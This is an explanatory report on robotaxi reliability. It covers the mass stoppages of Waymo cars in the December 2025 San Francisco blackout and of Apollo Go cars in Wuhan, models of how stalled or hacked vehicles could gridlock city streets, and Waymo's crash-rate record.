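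Developers reply that the gap shrinks with experience. Waymo says it uses data from incidents to improve its cars, according to BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer*. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers found that larger models trained with more computation predicted road users' movements more accurately. The improvement followed a power law, so each further halving of the error requires multiplying the computation by the same factor.

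How much more driving helps depends on how many kinds of rare event there are and how common each one is. In the earlier example, with 10,000 equally rare kinds, ten times as much driving would leave almost none unseen. Suppose instead that the number of kinds is unlimited and that their frequency falls with the square of their rank, so the hundredth most common kind is 10,000 times rarer than the most common. The rate at which a car meets new kinds then falls only with the square root of the total distance driven, so ten times the experience makes new kinds about three times rarer per kilometre. If the fleet also drives ten times as far each week, it meets about three times as many new kinds a week.

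That would explain how a company's cars could improve while strange incidents became more frequent. Waymo's fleet quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars, and Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that such incidents are becoming more common. In San Francisco on the Fourth of July, at least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks. But rarity is a poor excuse for failures in situations that human drivers meet every week. A federal regulator wrote that month that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme" cases, and the same is true of roadworks.

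Simulation can supply examples that the road doesn't. In February 2026 Waymo described a simulator that generates camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have rarely or never encountered, including a flooded street. Two months later its cars drove into real floods. Waymo may not have trained those cars on such scenes, so the incidents aren't proof that simulation fails, but they show that a company can simulate a hazard without having taught its cars to handle it. Engineers also still have to think of a hazard before they can simulate it.

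Additional sensors help most when a car would otherwise fail to detect an obstacle. A lidar can measure that something solid is ahead even if no neural network can classify it, and radar works in fog. But sensors had picked up the hazard in both the Cruise and Waymo cases. Cruise's car had a camera view of the woman's legs, and Waymo's cars slowed for the water. Koopman argues that good sensors and fast reactions make safety possible but don't replace an understanding of the scene.

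In *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues ask whether the problems are universal or tied to particular technical approaches, and report no consensus among experts on which obstacles are critical. Waymo's claim that its cars cause 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers doesn't settle these questions, since a car can be safe on average and still fail badly in unfamiliar scenes.

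Cummings's account fits the failures well, but recalls are a biased sample because they include the floods that cars drove into and omit the unusual scenes that cars handled correctly the first time. Her strong claim, that present methods cannot overcome brittleness, is therefore unproven, and models that use general knowledge from text and images may weaken it. The weaker claim, that more driving data alone will not remove brittleness soon, has much better support. To test the strong claim, developers would have to publish how often their cars meet kinds of scenes absent from training and how often the cars handle them safely the first time.

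## How can one fault stop a whole fleet?

In the Cruise collision, errors passed from one part of a single car's software to the next. Robotaxis in a fleet also depend on things they share, such as software, maps, a data link and the people who respond to their requests for help. If any of these fails or runs short, many cars can stop at once, even when every car is working properly. Waymo's cars stopped all over San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025. About three months later, around 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan.

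### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Before crossing, it sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go, and it waits at the junction until someone answers. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later. But they also sent far more requests than usual, and the assistants fell behind.

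The times below come mostly from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. One is from Waymo (2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also includes accounts from the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic signals are already out |
| 2:18 p.m. | Firefighters set out for the substation, where the first crew finds a Waymo blocking traffic |
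| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline and ask it to move the car |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of the crews |
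| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32, the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area of the Grant Avenue fire, but 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get the Waymo moved.

Dispatchers also had to queue on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called it 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually asked Waymo's chief executive by phone to take the cars off the road. Dispatchers had already had trouble with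 the hotline on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo's cars were still on the streets after it suspended the service. It let most passengers finish their trips, then had its cars pull over so it could bring them back in waves. Cars that were still moving had to cross more dark junctions, which probably explains part of the evening peak in reports. Some people may also have reported cars that had been stuck for a while.

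The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the true numbers were much higher, because its staff were too busy keeping services running to record them all.

### How many cars stopped?

At a commission conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to say how often its cars had stopped. Its representative conceded only a "small number of instances" in which the cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The commission counts such a stop only if the car cannot proceed without outside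 help, but Waymo says it can't always tell whether the help was necessary.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mistakenly described this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March. Only 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at any time during those 11 hours, and a company spokesperson also put the number at just over 800 when speaking to The Voice of San Francisco. The 1,593 are therefore stops, an average of almost two per car. Some cars may have stopped several times and others not at all.

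Dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Waymo says the total includes cars held up by congestion or by another stationary vehicle. San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) objected that the total leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, which can still cause long tailbacks at a junction with no working lights. The alliance represents drivers who compete with Waymo, but its objection is correct.

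More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the others, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, someone had to retrieve the car. Not all of those cars blocked a lane, because some had parked out of traffic.

The alliance also pointed out that Waymo had left out of its filing the number of requests, the assistants' response times, the number of cars that waited at dark signals, and the average and longest stop times. Reconstructing the backlog would require these figures.

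### How a backlog forms

A hypothetical example shows how a well-staffed service could fall behind. Suppose a service has 70 assistants, about the number Waymo reported in early 2026, and each request takes 30 seconds. The assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If the fleet normally sends 50 a minute, only 25 assistants are busy on average, and the service has almost three times the capacity it needs.

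That margin is ample as long as the requests are independent. If they arrive at random at an average of 50 a minute, the number in any one minute typically varies by about 7, the square root of 50, so a minute with 140 requests would practically never happen. In a blackout, however, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at the same time.

Suppose 800 cars are driving among dark signals, and the assistants handle the 50 ordinary requests first, which leaves capacity for 90 blackout requests a minute. If each car asks again 4 minutes after its last answer, 800 moving cars would send 200 requests a minute, so a queue builds up.

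A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue levels off when the cars still moving send 90 requests a minute, the rate at which the assistants clear them. That takes 90 × 4 = 360 cars. The other 440 are standing at junctions, where each waits 440 ÷ 90, or about 5 minutes.

If each car asks only after 16 minutes, the 800 cars send about 50 requests a minute. The assistants can handle those and the ordinary requests, so no lasting backlog forms.

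| Time from an answer to the car's next request | Cars standing at any moment | Average time standing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 24 | 30 seconds |
| 9 minutes | 42 | 30 seconds |
| 6 minutes | 260 | 2.9 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 440 | 4.9 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 620 | 6.9 minutes |

In the first two rows, the only stopped cars are those whose requests an assistant is answering, apart from brief random delays. The tipping point is about 8.4 minutes. A fleet just above that seems to be coping, but a few more dark signals on each route can leave hundreds of cars waiting. This fits what Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said at the March hearing. He said the cars got through the early stages of the blackout without many problems, then overloaded the assistants as it continued into the evening.

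The backlog also forms quickly. In the 4-minute case, about 400 cars are stopped within ten minutes of the first request, so a manager who takes an hour to react is far too late to prevent it.

These figures are invented, apart from the number of assistants and the approximate number of cars. The 829 Waymos were not all in the affected area at once, and the assistants may have needed more or less than 30 seconds. The calculation also assumes that a car can leave as soon as it has an answer, which was not always true. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five are waiting in a single lane and an assistant answers the fifth one first, that car still can't move. By the time the lane clears, the scene may have changed and the car may have to request help again. Before Waymo confirmed the backlog, Smith suggested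 that poor handling of the queue could make delays escalate beyond what a shortage of staff would cause.

A photograph in the taxi drivers' filing shows at least ten Waymos lined up on Broadway, where there is a stop sign instead of a traffic light. One hesitant car at the front might explain the line, since a dark traffic light does not directly explain it.

### Should Waymo have suspended service earlier?

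Koopman told Fortune that the trouble was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. It did not look to him like a software failure in the cars. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

Waymo's own figures support most of this reading. Its cars could cross dark junctions, and nearly all those that stopped eventually drove on. But the management problem came partly from the software, because Waymo's engineers had designed the cars to request confirmation and wait for it. The company says it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. They became a hazard when hundreds of cars needed confirmation at once.

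The timing also supports Koopman. The first complaint about a stalled Waymo reached the city's 311 information line at around 2:30 p.m., according to Lightsource's *wtf happened to waymo during the blackout*, which reproduces a local press report. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service 55 minutes later. In the illustrative calculation, 70 assistants could keep up with about 400 cars that each requested help every 4 minutes, so taking half the cars off the road in time would have prevented the backlog. Withdrawing cars early is also easier, because they can still get quick answers on the way to the depot.

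Sam Cooper, who works on incident response at Waymo, told the hearing that the company delayed cancelling trips and pausing service because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. That concern was reasonable, since the blackout had also disrupted the city's trains, but it only justified finishing trips already under way. Waymo could have stopped accepting new passengers much sooner. The company also said that the electricity utility had been too optimistic about when power would return. An operator that keeps its cars running until such an estimate proves wrong will usually act too late.

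### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Jain said at the hearing that cars in a regional outage need not contact remote assistance about dark signals at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for ranking problems by urgency. Cooper promised the city a line that would always be open during large-scale events (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

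Reducing the number of requests is probably the most effective of these changes. In the 4-minute case, Waymo would need about 114 assistants, all constantly busy, to avoid a lasting backlog. If the cars sent requests every 16 minutes instead, about 50 assistants would be enough.

The change also removes a human check. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, every car in the region may make the same mistake. The 7,000 crossings are evidence that the cars usually handle dark junctions, but Waymo has not disclosed how many of those crossings an assistant confirmed first.

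A fix for dark traffic signals may not help in other emergencies. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, cracked roads or people walking in the street, and marking the area as blacked out would not resolve those requests. Cars also need a working data link to receive notice that they are in a marked region. Smith wondered whether the December blackout had cut Waymo's wireless links, though the company described a backlog, which implies that requests were getting through.

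### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). TechNode reported that some had stopped in fast lanes or on elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, and that other vehicles rear-ended several of them. The police said nobody was injured.

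*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, describes a passenger named Lu Guanggu whose robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. The app showed his trip as still active, and nobody at customer service answered. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Lu could have opened the door, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

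One other passenger pressed the emergency button several times, was cut off each time, and then phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another got through in just over ten seconds. The agent said there was a network fault and let the passenger get out. By the early hours of 1 April, police and company staff had gone from car to car, brought everyone to safety and towed the vehicles away.

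Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. In early August, passengers could again call cars in three districts, mostly away from the busy city centre. In the meantime, China's central authorities had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

### What stopped the cars in Wuhan?

The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure". On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the results of an investigation. Five months later, Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

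Chinese press reports offer a more specific but unconfirmed explanation. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the outage, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre in which they stopped where they were. The commentary puts the number of cars at 80 to 100 and gives no source for the cause. The day after the outage, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought that so many cars stopping together pointed to a broken connection with the company's computers rather than a failure of the driving software.

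Simultaneous stops are good evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be a lost connection, a faulty software update or a corrupted map. An industry source quoted by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper thought that some unexpected event had triggered the cars' safety self-check. That event could have been a lost connection or a fault in software that all the cars run.

The passengers' accounts give some support to the cloud explanation. Both the automated voice and the customer service agent gave the network as the cause, though they may have been repeating a standard message. At least one passenger could make a voice call from the car, so the mobile network had not failed completely, and the problem may have been in Baidu's own computers. Lu's car drove off the carriageway after the emergency system responded, which suggests that its driving software still worked.

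The summary of Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan as of late 2024. If only about 100 stopped, the rest may have been parked, or the fault may have affected only some of the connections. The police officer's figure was also a minimum, so more may have stopped.

### Common cause and cascade in the same outage

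In San Francisco, the failures began at the substation and cascaded from the electricity grid to the streets. If the power had stayed on, the traffic signals would have worked, the cars would not have needed confirmation, and the ambulance would probably have arrived on time.

The Waymo stoppage began as a common-cause failure among the cars. Each car requested help because it had met dark traffic signals and followed the same rule as the others, not because another car had done so. Fixing the first car to stop would therefore have left the others stopped at their junctions.

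The cars then began to delay each other. Each request for remote help made the other cars wait slightly longer, although a 30-second request adds less than half a second when 70 assistants share the work. Blocking a lane did far more harm, because one stopped Waymo could hold up every vehicle behind it, including other Waymos, a bus or an ambulance. Stalled cars also led dispatchers to call the hotline, so the shortage of remote assistants helped overload the separate staff who answered it.

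The stops in Wuhan were almost certainly a common-cause failure, whichever explanation is correct. No report suggests that one Apollo Go car's stop triggered another's. The cascade came afterwards, when other vehicles hit the stationary cars and passengers overwhelmed customer service. Much of the harm came from the cars' response to the original fault, which was to stop. Stopping causes little trouble when one car does it on a quiet street, but it can block a city's traffic when a hundred cars do it on main roads.

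San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026 that was not caused by dark traffic signals. Dozens of Waymos stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). KQED reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours.

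The same traffic jam drained all these cars' batteries, and the cars that ran out of charge made the jam worse. An electric car uses energy while it stands still because its computers, sensors and air conditioning stay on. Suppose they draw 3 kilowatts and the car has 6 kilowatt-hours left. After two hours in traffic it cannot move, and the cars behind it have to wait longer and use more of their own charge. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* describes cars that stopped in the road in this way and added to gridlock that lasted for hours. A remote assistant can't help a car with an empty battery, so even a perfect fix for the December backlog would not have helped these cars.

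### Was the problem the missing driver or the shortage of people on call?

A human taxi driver at a dark junction decides for herself when to go, so if 800 taxis each have a driver, a shortage of office staff does not stop any of them. In that sense, the December backlog could happen only because the taxis had no drivers.

A driver also helps after a vehicle has stopped in the wrong place, because a firefighter can shout to her to move. With a driverless car, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then try to talk to the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away.

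Human drivers may also have handled the blackout badly. Police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and Waymo says the size of the outage was one of the main causes of the gridlock. The city had no comparable count of how often human drivers blocked an ambulance or a bus. The evidence shows that Waymos made the emergency worse, but it doesn't show whether the same number of human-driven taxis would have done less harm.

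The better explanation for San Francisco is that hundreds of cars needed answers from too few people at the same time. The cars could cross, and Waymo's remedy lets them do so more often without putting anyone at the wheel. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who sponsored the March hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies. Extra staff would help with unexpected problems that software updates don't cover, but in the illustrative case Waymo would need more than four times its normal number of assistants within minutes.

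Smith's analysis suggests that the shortage should have mattered less. He thinks a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help in a way that a human driver would not, because the remote assistant has in effect become part of the fallback. A car that can keep driving safely or reach a proper minimal risk condition while it waits would fit Level 4, and a slow answer would mainly inconvenience its passengers.

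In Wuhan, the missing driver probably mattered more. If the cars stopped because they had lost their connection, extra remote assistants could not have reached them, but a driver could have kept going without a network. Even then, the cars only needed to be able to get out of traffic on their own. Zhu argued that they should have been able to pull over, and a draft of China's new national standard requires a car to control itself safely when its connection or remote assistance fails. If the cause was instead a fault in the driving software, that ability might have failed too, and a driver would have been a much more valuable backup.

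## Can stalled or attacked vehicles bring a road network to a halt?

About 100 stopped cars caused hours of trouble in Wuhan, but there are no reports that they closed the city's whole road network. Whether stopped cars could do that depends on how many there are, where they stop and for how long. Researchers have measured how ordinary congestion spreads through real cities, but stalled cars have brought a whole city's traffic to a halt only in simulations.

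### From a blocked lane to gridlock

A stalled car first reduces the road's capacity. Suppose a street has two lanes leading to a traffic light, and each lane lets 900 cars an hour through. If 1,200 cars arrive every hour and a stalled car blocks one lane, the queue grows by 300 cars an hour, or five a minute. If the previous junction is 100 metres back, the two lanes hold about 28 cars at 7 metres each, so the queue reaches that junction in less than six minutes.

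In the next stage, which traffic engineers call spillback, cars at the previous junction can't leave it even on a green light because the street ahead is full (*Revisiting mesoscopic traffic flow simulation in SUMO*, 2026). Some drivers enter the junction anyway and are still there when the light changes, so they block the cross street and a second queue starts to grow. If queues fill all four sides of a city block, each is stuck behind the next and none can move, which is gridlock in the strict sense.

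Measurements support the idea that congestion spreads this way. *Modeling Multistability and Hysteresis in Urban Congestion Spreading* (2025) used data from real cities to estimate how often individual roads switch between free-flowing and congested. Congestion spread from road to road much like an infection, and congestion on neighbouring roads slowed recovery. *Gridlock Models with the IBM Mega Traffic Simulator* (Elmegreen, Gokmen and Habtemariam, 2024) simulated rush hours in eight cities. Gridlock began at junctions regardless of how much road space was free elsewhere, and clogged roads could take twice as long to clear as to fill. The simulated roads had no traffic lights and drivers couldn't change their routes, so the exact times may not apply to real streets.

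Most blocked lanes don't cause gridlock, because drivers drive around them. In March 2026, residents of Culver City, California, complained that Waymo cars kept getting stuck while turning right at a major junction. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* describes a bottleneck there and drivers merging into other lanes, but no wider breakdown.

### When a street network falls apart

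Percolation theory is the mathematics of when a network stops being connected. If a city's streets are closed at random, one at a time, drivers at first take detours, and only a few corners of the city become unreachable. Around a critical share of closures, the large connected piece quickly breaks into many small ones. On a very large square grid, this happens when half the streets are closed. A driver can probably still cross the city by a winding route with 45% closed, but she can't get far from where she started with 55% closed.

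Ordinary traffic shows a similar pattern if slow roads are counted as closed. Researchers pick a speed, keep only the roads where traffic moves faster than that, and then raise the speed until the network breaks up. *On the stability of traffic breakup patterns in urban networks* (2021) found that the resulting pieces stay much the same from one hour to the next and are predictable from day to day. The review *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) reports that a few bottleneck roads held the larger pieces together in Beijing. This is good evidence that road networks can break up suddenly, but drivers can still use a slow road, while a row of stalled cars may block it completely.

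### Stalled cars in Manhattan

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how many cars would have to stop at once to split Manhattan's street network into disconnected parts. They began by modeling a single road on which randomly chosen cars stopped. The road was blocked when stopped cars stood across all its lanes, too close together for other cars to weave between them.

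In their model, two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes leave no way through if their centres are less than 14 metres apart along the road. On a two-lane road 1 km long, a random pair is that close about 2.8% of the time. Six stopped cars in each lane make 36 pairs, and the chance that none of them blocks the road is 0.972 multiplied by itself 36 times, or 36%. The road therefore closes about 64% of the time. The same formula gives these results for other cases:

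| Stopped cars per km in each lane | Two-lane road closes | Three-lane road closes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

Vivek and colleagues then used the formula to close streets at random on a map of Manhattan. They treated the city as broken up when the second-largest connected piece of the street network reached its greatest size and was comparable to the largest. That happened at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, roughly a tenth of the number that would fit bumper to bumper. With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars on the island, more than 95% of the streets stayed connected. Even so, in one run, 2,500 cars closed over 70% of the roads in a neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

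The next table combines results from the paper and from *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), Georgia Tech's own account of the study.

| Share of all cars that stop | Traffic at the time | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Rush hour | Emergency vehicles can't get through quickly |
| 20% | Intermediate | Emergency vehicles can't get through quickly |
| About 30% | Intermediate | The street network breaks up |
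| 20% | Rush hour | Nobody can cross the city |

The model covers only the moments after the cars stop. It leaves out the queues that would spill into other streets. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, said including them would probably reduce the number of cars needed significantly. The model also leaves out tow trucks and drivers who push their cars aside, which would help the city recover.

The threshold also depends on the city. Manhattan's grid offers many detours. Carmona, de Noronha and colleagues (2020) used a different model in *Cracking urban mobility* and found that downtown Boston is significantly more vulnerable.

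### How does a robotaxi fleet compare?

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. The largest group is in the San Francisco area, with more than 1,200 cars across over 330 square miles, according to figures relayed by Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

The San Francisco area's 1,200 robotaxis amount to fewer than four per square mile. Manhattan covers about 23 square miles, so the 2,500 stopped cars that left its network mostly connected would be nearly 110 per square mile. If Waymo's whole fleet grew fivefold and the San Francisco area kept the same boundaries and share of the fleet, it would have about 18 robotaxis per square mile. The current 1,200 would be 10% of the traffic only if there were just 12,000 cars on all the area's roads.

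If the vehicles in the present fleet stopped at random, they would therefore be far too few to break up the road network of a city like the one in the model. Privately owned cars are a greater concern. Vivek and colleagues found that the four largest manufacturers each accounted for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. In their model, stopping every car from one of them at rush hour had a more than 40% chance of causing citywide disruption, and stopping every car from two had a more than 95% chance. The estimate for any one manufacturer is an upper limit, since older cars have no internet connection.

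During a blackout, however, robotaxis stop at junctions because that is where the dark signals are. Vivek and colleagues assumed that cars stop at random, and they ignored junctions because a randomly stopped car seldom ends up in one. They estimated that this left out only about one blocked junction in all of Manhattan.

Suppose a district has 400 junctions joined by 760 two-lane streets, each 150 metres long, and 112 cars stop. If they stop at random, they close about one street on average. If they stop in pairs and each pair blocks a junction, they close 56 junctions, or 14%. *When Hackers Target Road Infrastructure* (Robinson, 2023) reports on a model of Washington, DC, in which jamming 14% of junctions with disabled vehicles made half of all routes inaccessible. The invented district isn't Washington, but the example shows that a fleet far below the Manhattan threshold could still cause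 serious disruption if its cars blocked junctions.

Some junctions also matter much more than others. *Resilient by Design* (Boeing and Ha, 2024) simulated trips in more than 8,000 urban areas and found that losing the most central junctions severely impaired the network. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) modeled Boston's morning rush hour and found that almost 80% of the quickest routes passed through 5% of the junctions. In the model, closing the most important junctions filled half the city with stopped cars within two to four hours.

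Those estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the model assumes that drivers whose usual route is blocked join the jam instead of finding another way. Simulated gridlock also depends on the software's settings. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, normally removes any vehicle that has been stationary for 300 seconds (*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, 2026), so this setting may determine whether a simulated jam clears or lasts for hours.

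Robotaxis have clustered on real streets without stopping traffic across a whole city. Fortune (2026) reported that a prankster got 50 Waymos sent to the same San Francisco street. In the city's December blackout, nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, whereas stopped cars in the Manhattan model never move again. The jam on 4 July was closer to the model, because cars with empty batteries had to wait for help. Waymo's roadside crews cleared some and tow trucks removed others, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026).

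### Braking waves

Automated cars can also disrupt traffic while they are moving. When one car slows, the car behind reacts slightly later and may have to brake harder. A line of cars is string stable if a slowdown shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. If the leader slows by 10 km/h and each follower slows by 10% more than the car ahead, the tenth follower slows by 26 km/h and the twentieth by 67 km/h. If each follower instead slows by 10% less than the car ahead, the tenth slows by 3.5 km/h.

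*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) tested seven car models with adaptive cruise control, which uses sensors to keep a gap to the car ahead. All seven were string unstable, meaning that a slowdown can grow as it passes down a line of cars. In a test with a line of identical cars, a 6 mph slowdown at the front grew to 25 mph, and the last car's system then switched off, so its driver had to take over during the sharpest slowdown in the line. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) tested an electric saloon and found that moderately long lines damped a realistic slowdown and only longer ones amplified it.

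A radio link between vehicles can make the line stable. Each car signals when it brakes, so the car behind can respond before the gap visibly shrinks and can safely follow more closely. But the shorter gap is safe only while the link works. At 108 km/h, a car covers 30 metres a second, so a gap of 0.6 seconds is 18 metres. If the link fails just as the car ahead brakes hard, and both cars can brake equally well, the car behind must start braking within 0.6 seconds to avoid a collision.

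Losing the link causes trouble even if nobody brakes. To follow safely with sensors alone, each car might need a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 45 metres, so it has to drop back another 27 metres from the car ahead. If a whole line loses its link, the tenth follower has to end up 270 metres further behind the leader. Doing that in 30 seconds means driving 32 km/h slower than the leader on average, which sends a braking wave into the traffic behind. The cars could open the gaps more gradually, but they would then be following too closely for longer.

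These figures come from calculations rather than tests, and they apply to vehicles that rely on a communication link to follow closely, such as some experimental lorry convoys. They do not apply to robotaxis that use their own sensors to keep their distance. A braking wave does not break up a street network by itself, but it can cause a collision that blocks a lane.

### One point of failure for many vehicles

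Vehicles of the same make often share software, an update server, and sometimes a link through which the company can control them. An attacker who gained control of any of these could affect many vehicles at once. This would be a common-cause failure, like the corrupted map that strands 300 taxis, but the attacker could wait for rush hour, while an accidental fault may well come at night, when the roads are nearly empty. An attacker may also disable a vehicle's main system and its backup together.

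The ability to control a whole fleet remotely is useful but risky. San Francisco's mayor wanted Waymo to take its cars off the road during the blackout, and an operator can do that quickly only if it can send an instruction to all of them. It is therefore important to limit what any one instruction can do and how many vehicles it can reach.

Vivek and colleagues propose dividing connected cars among separate networks. In their model, if a city had 20 networks, each serving 5% of the connected cars, the loss of any one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the city's road network. Staged software updates similarly limit the damage by changing a few vehicles at a time. But separate networks help only if they don't share a weakness, because a single attack could disable all 20 if they ran identical software.

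The Manhattan study shows how much damage such an attack might do. Its researchers said they were not cybersecurity experts and made no claim about how likely an attack is. Neither of the large robotaxi stoppages is known to have been an attack.

### Power, mobile networks and cars

Axios reported that the San Francisco blackout disabled mobile networks as well as traffic signals, although Waymo's cars could evidently still send many requests for help. A longer power cut could be worse, because the backup batteries at mobile masts eventually run out. The cars might then lose their mobile connection hours after the traffic lights failed, when many of them were already waiting for help.

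Cars can also affect the services they depend on, since a car stalled by a power cut could delay the people dealing with the cause of the cut. The first fire crew sent to the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic, but there is no report on whether that car prolonged the blackout.

Stalled cars could also overload a mobile network. If 20 robotaxis at one junction each send video at 5 megabits a second, the nearest mast must carry 100 megabits a second from them alone, perhaps while residents without home internet are using it too. When the power returns, the fleet needs to recharge. If 1,200 cars charge at 100 kilowatts each, they draw 120 megawatts just as the electricity company is reconnecting its other customers. An operator can avoid this by staggering the charging, if enough cars have the charge left to wait.

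## Is driving safer on average without a human in the loop?

Waymo, whose cars stalled across San Francisco, has the most closely studied crash record of any driverless fleet. Its cars crash far less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. This is good evidence about Waymo's ordinary driving, but weak evidence about other companies' cars or how often a whole fleet will fail together.

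### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. The Waymo crashes came from reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and the human benchmark came from police crash records and state mileage figures for similar vehicles, roads and places. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes per mile that injured anyone, set off an airbag, or caused a suspected serious injury or death.

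The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's rate of these collisions was 96% below the benchmark for those that injured someone (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% below for those that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types in the peer-reviewed study was significantly more common for Waymo.

Waymo has since used the same methods on 271.3 million miles in five urban areas, up to June 2026.

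| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Crashes expected of humans / Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 / 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 / 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 / 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

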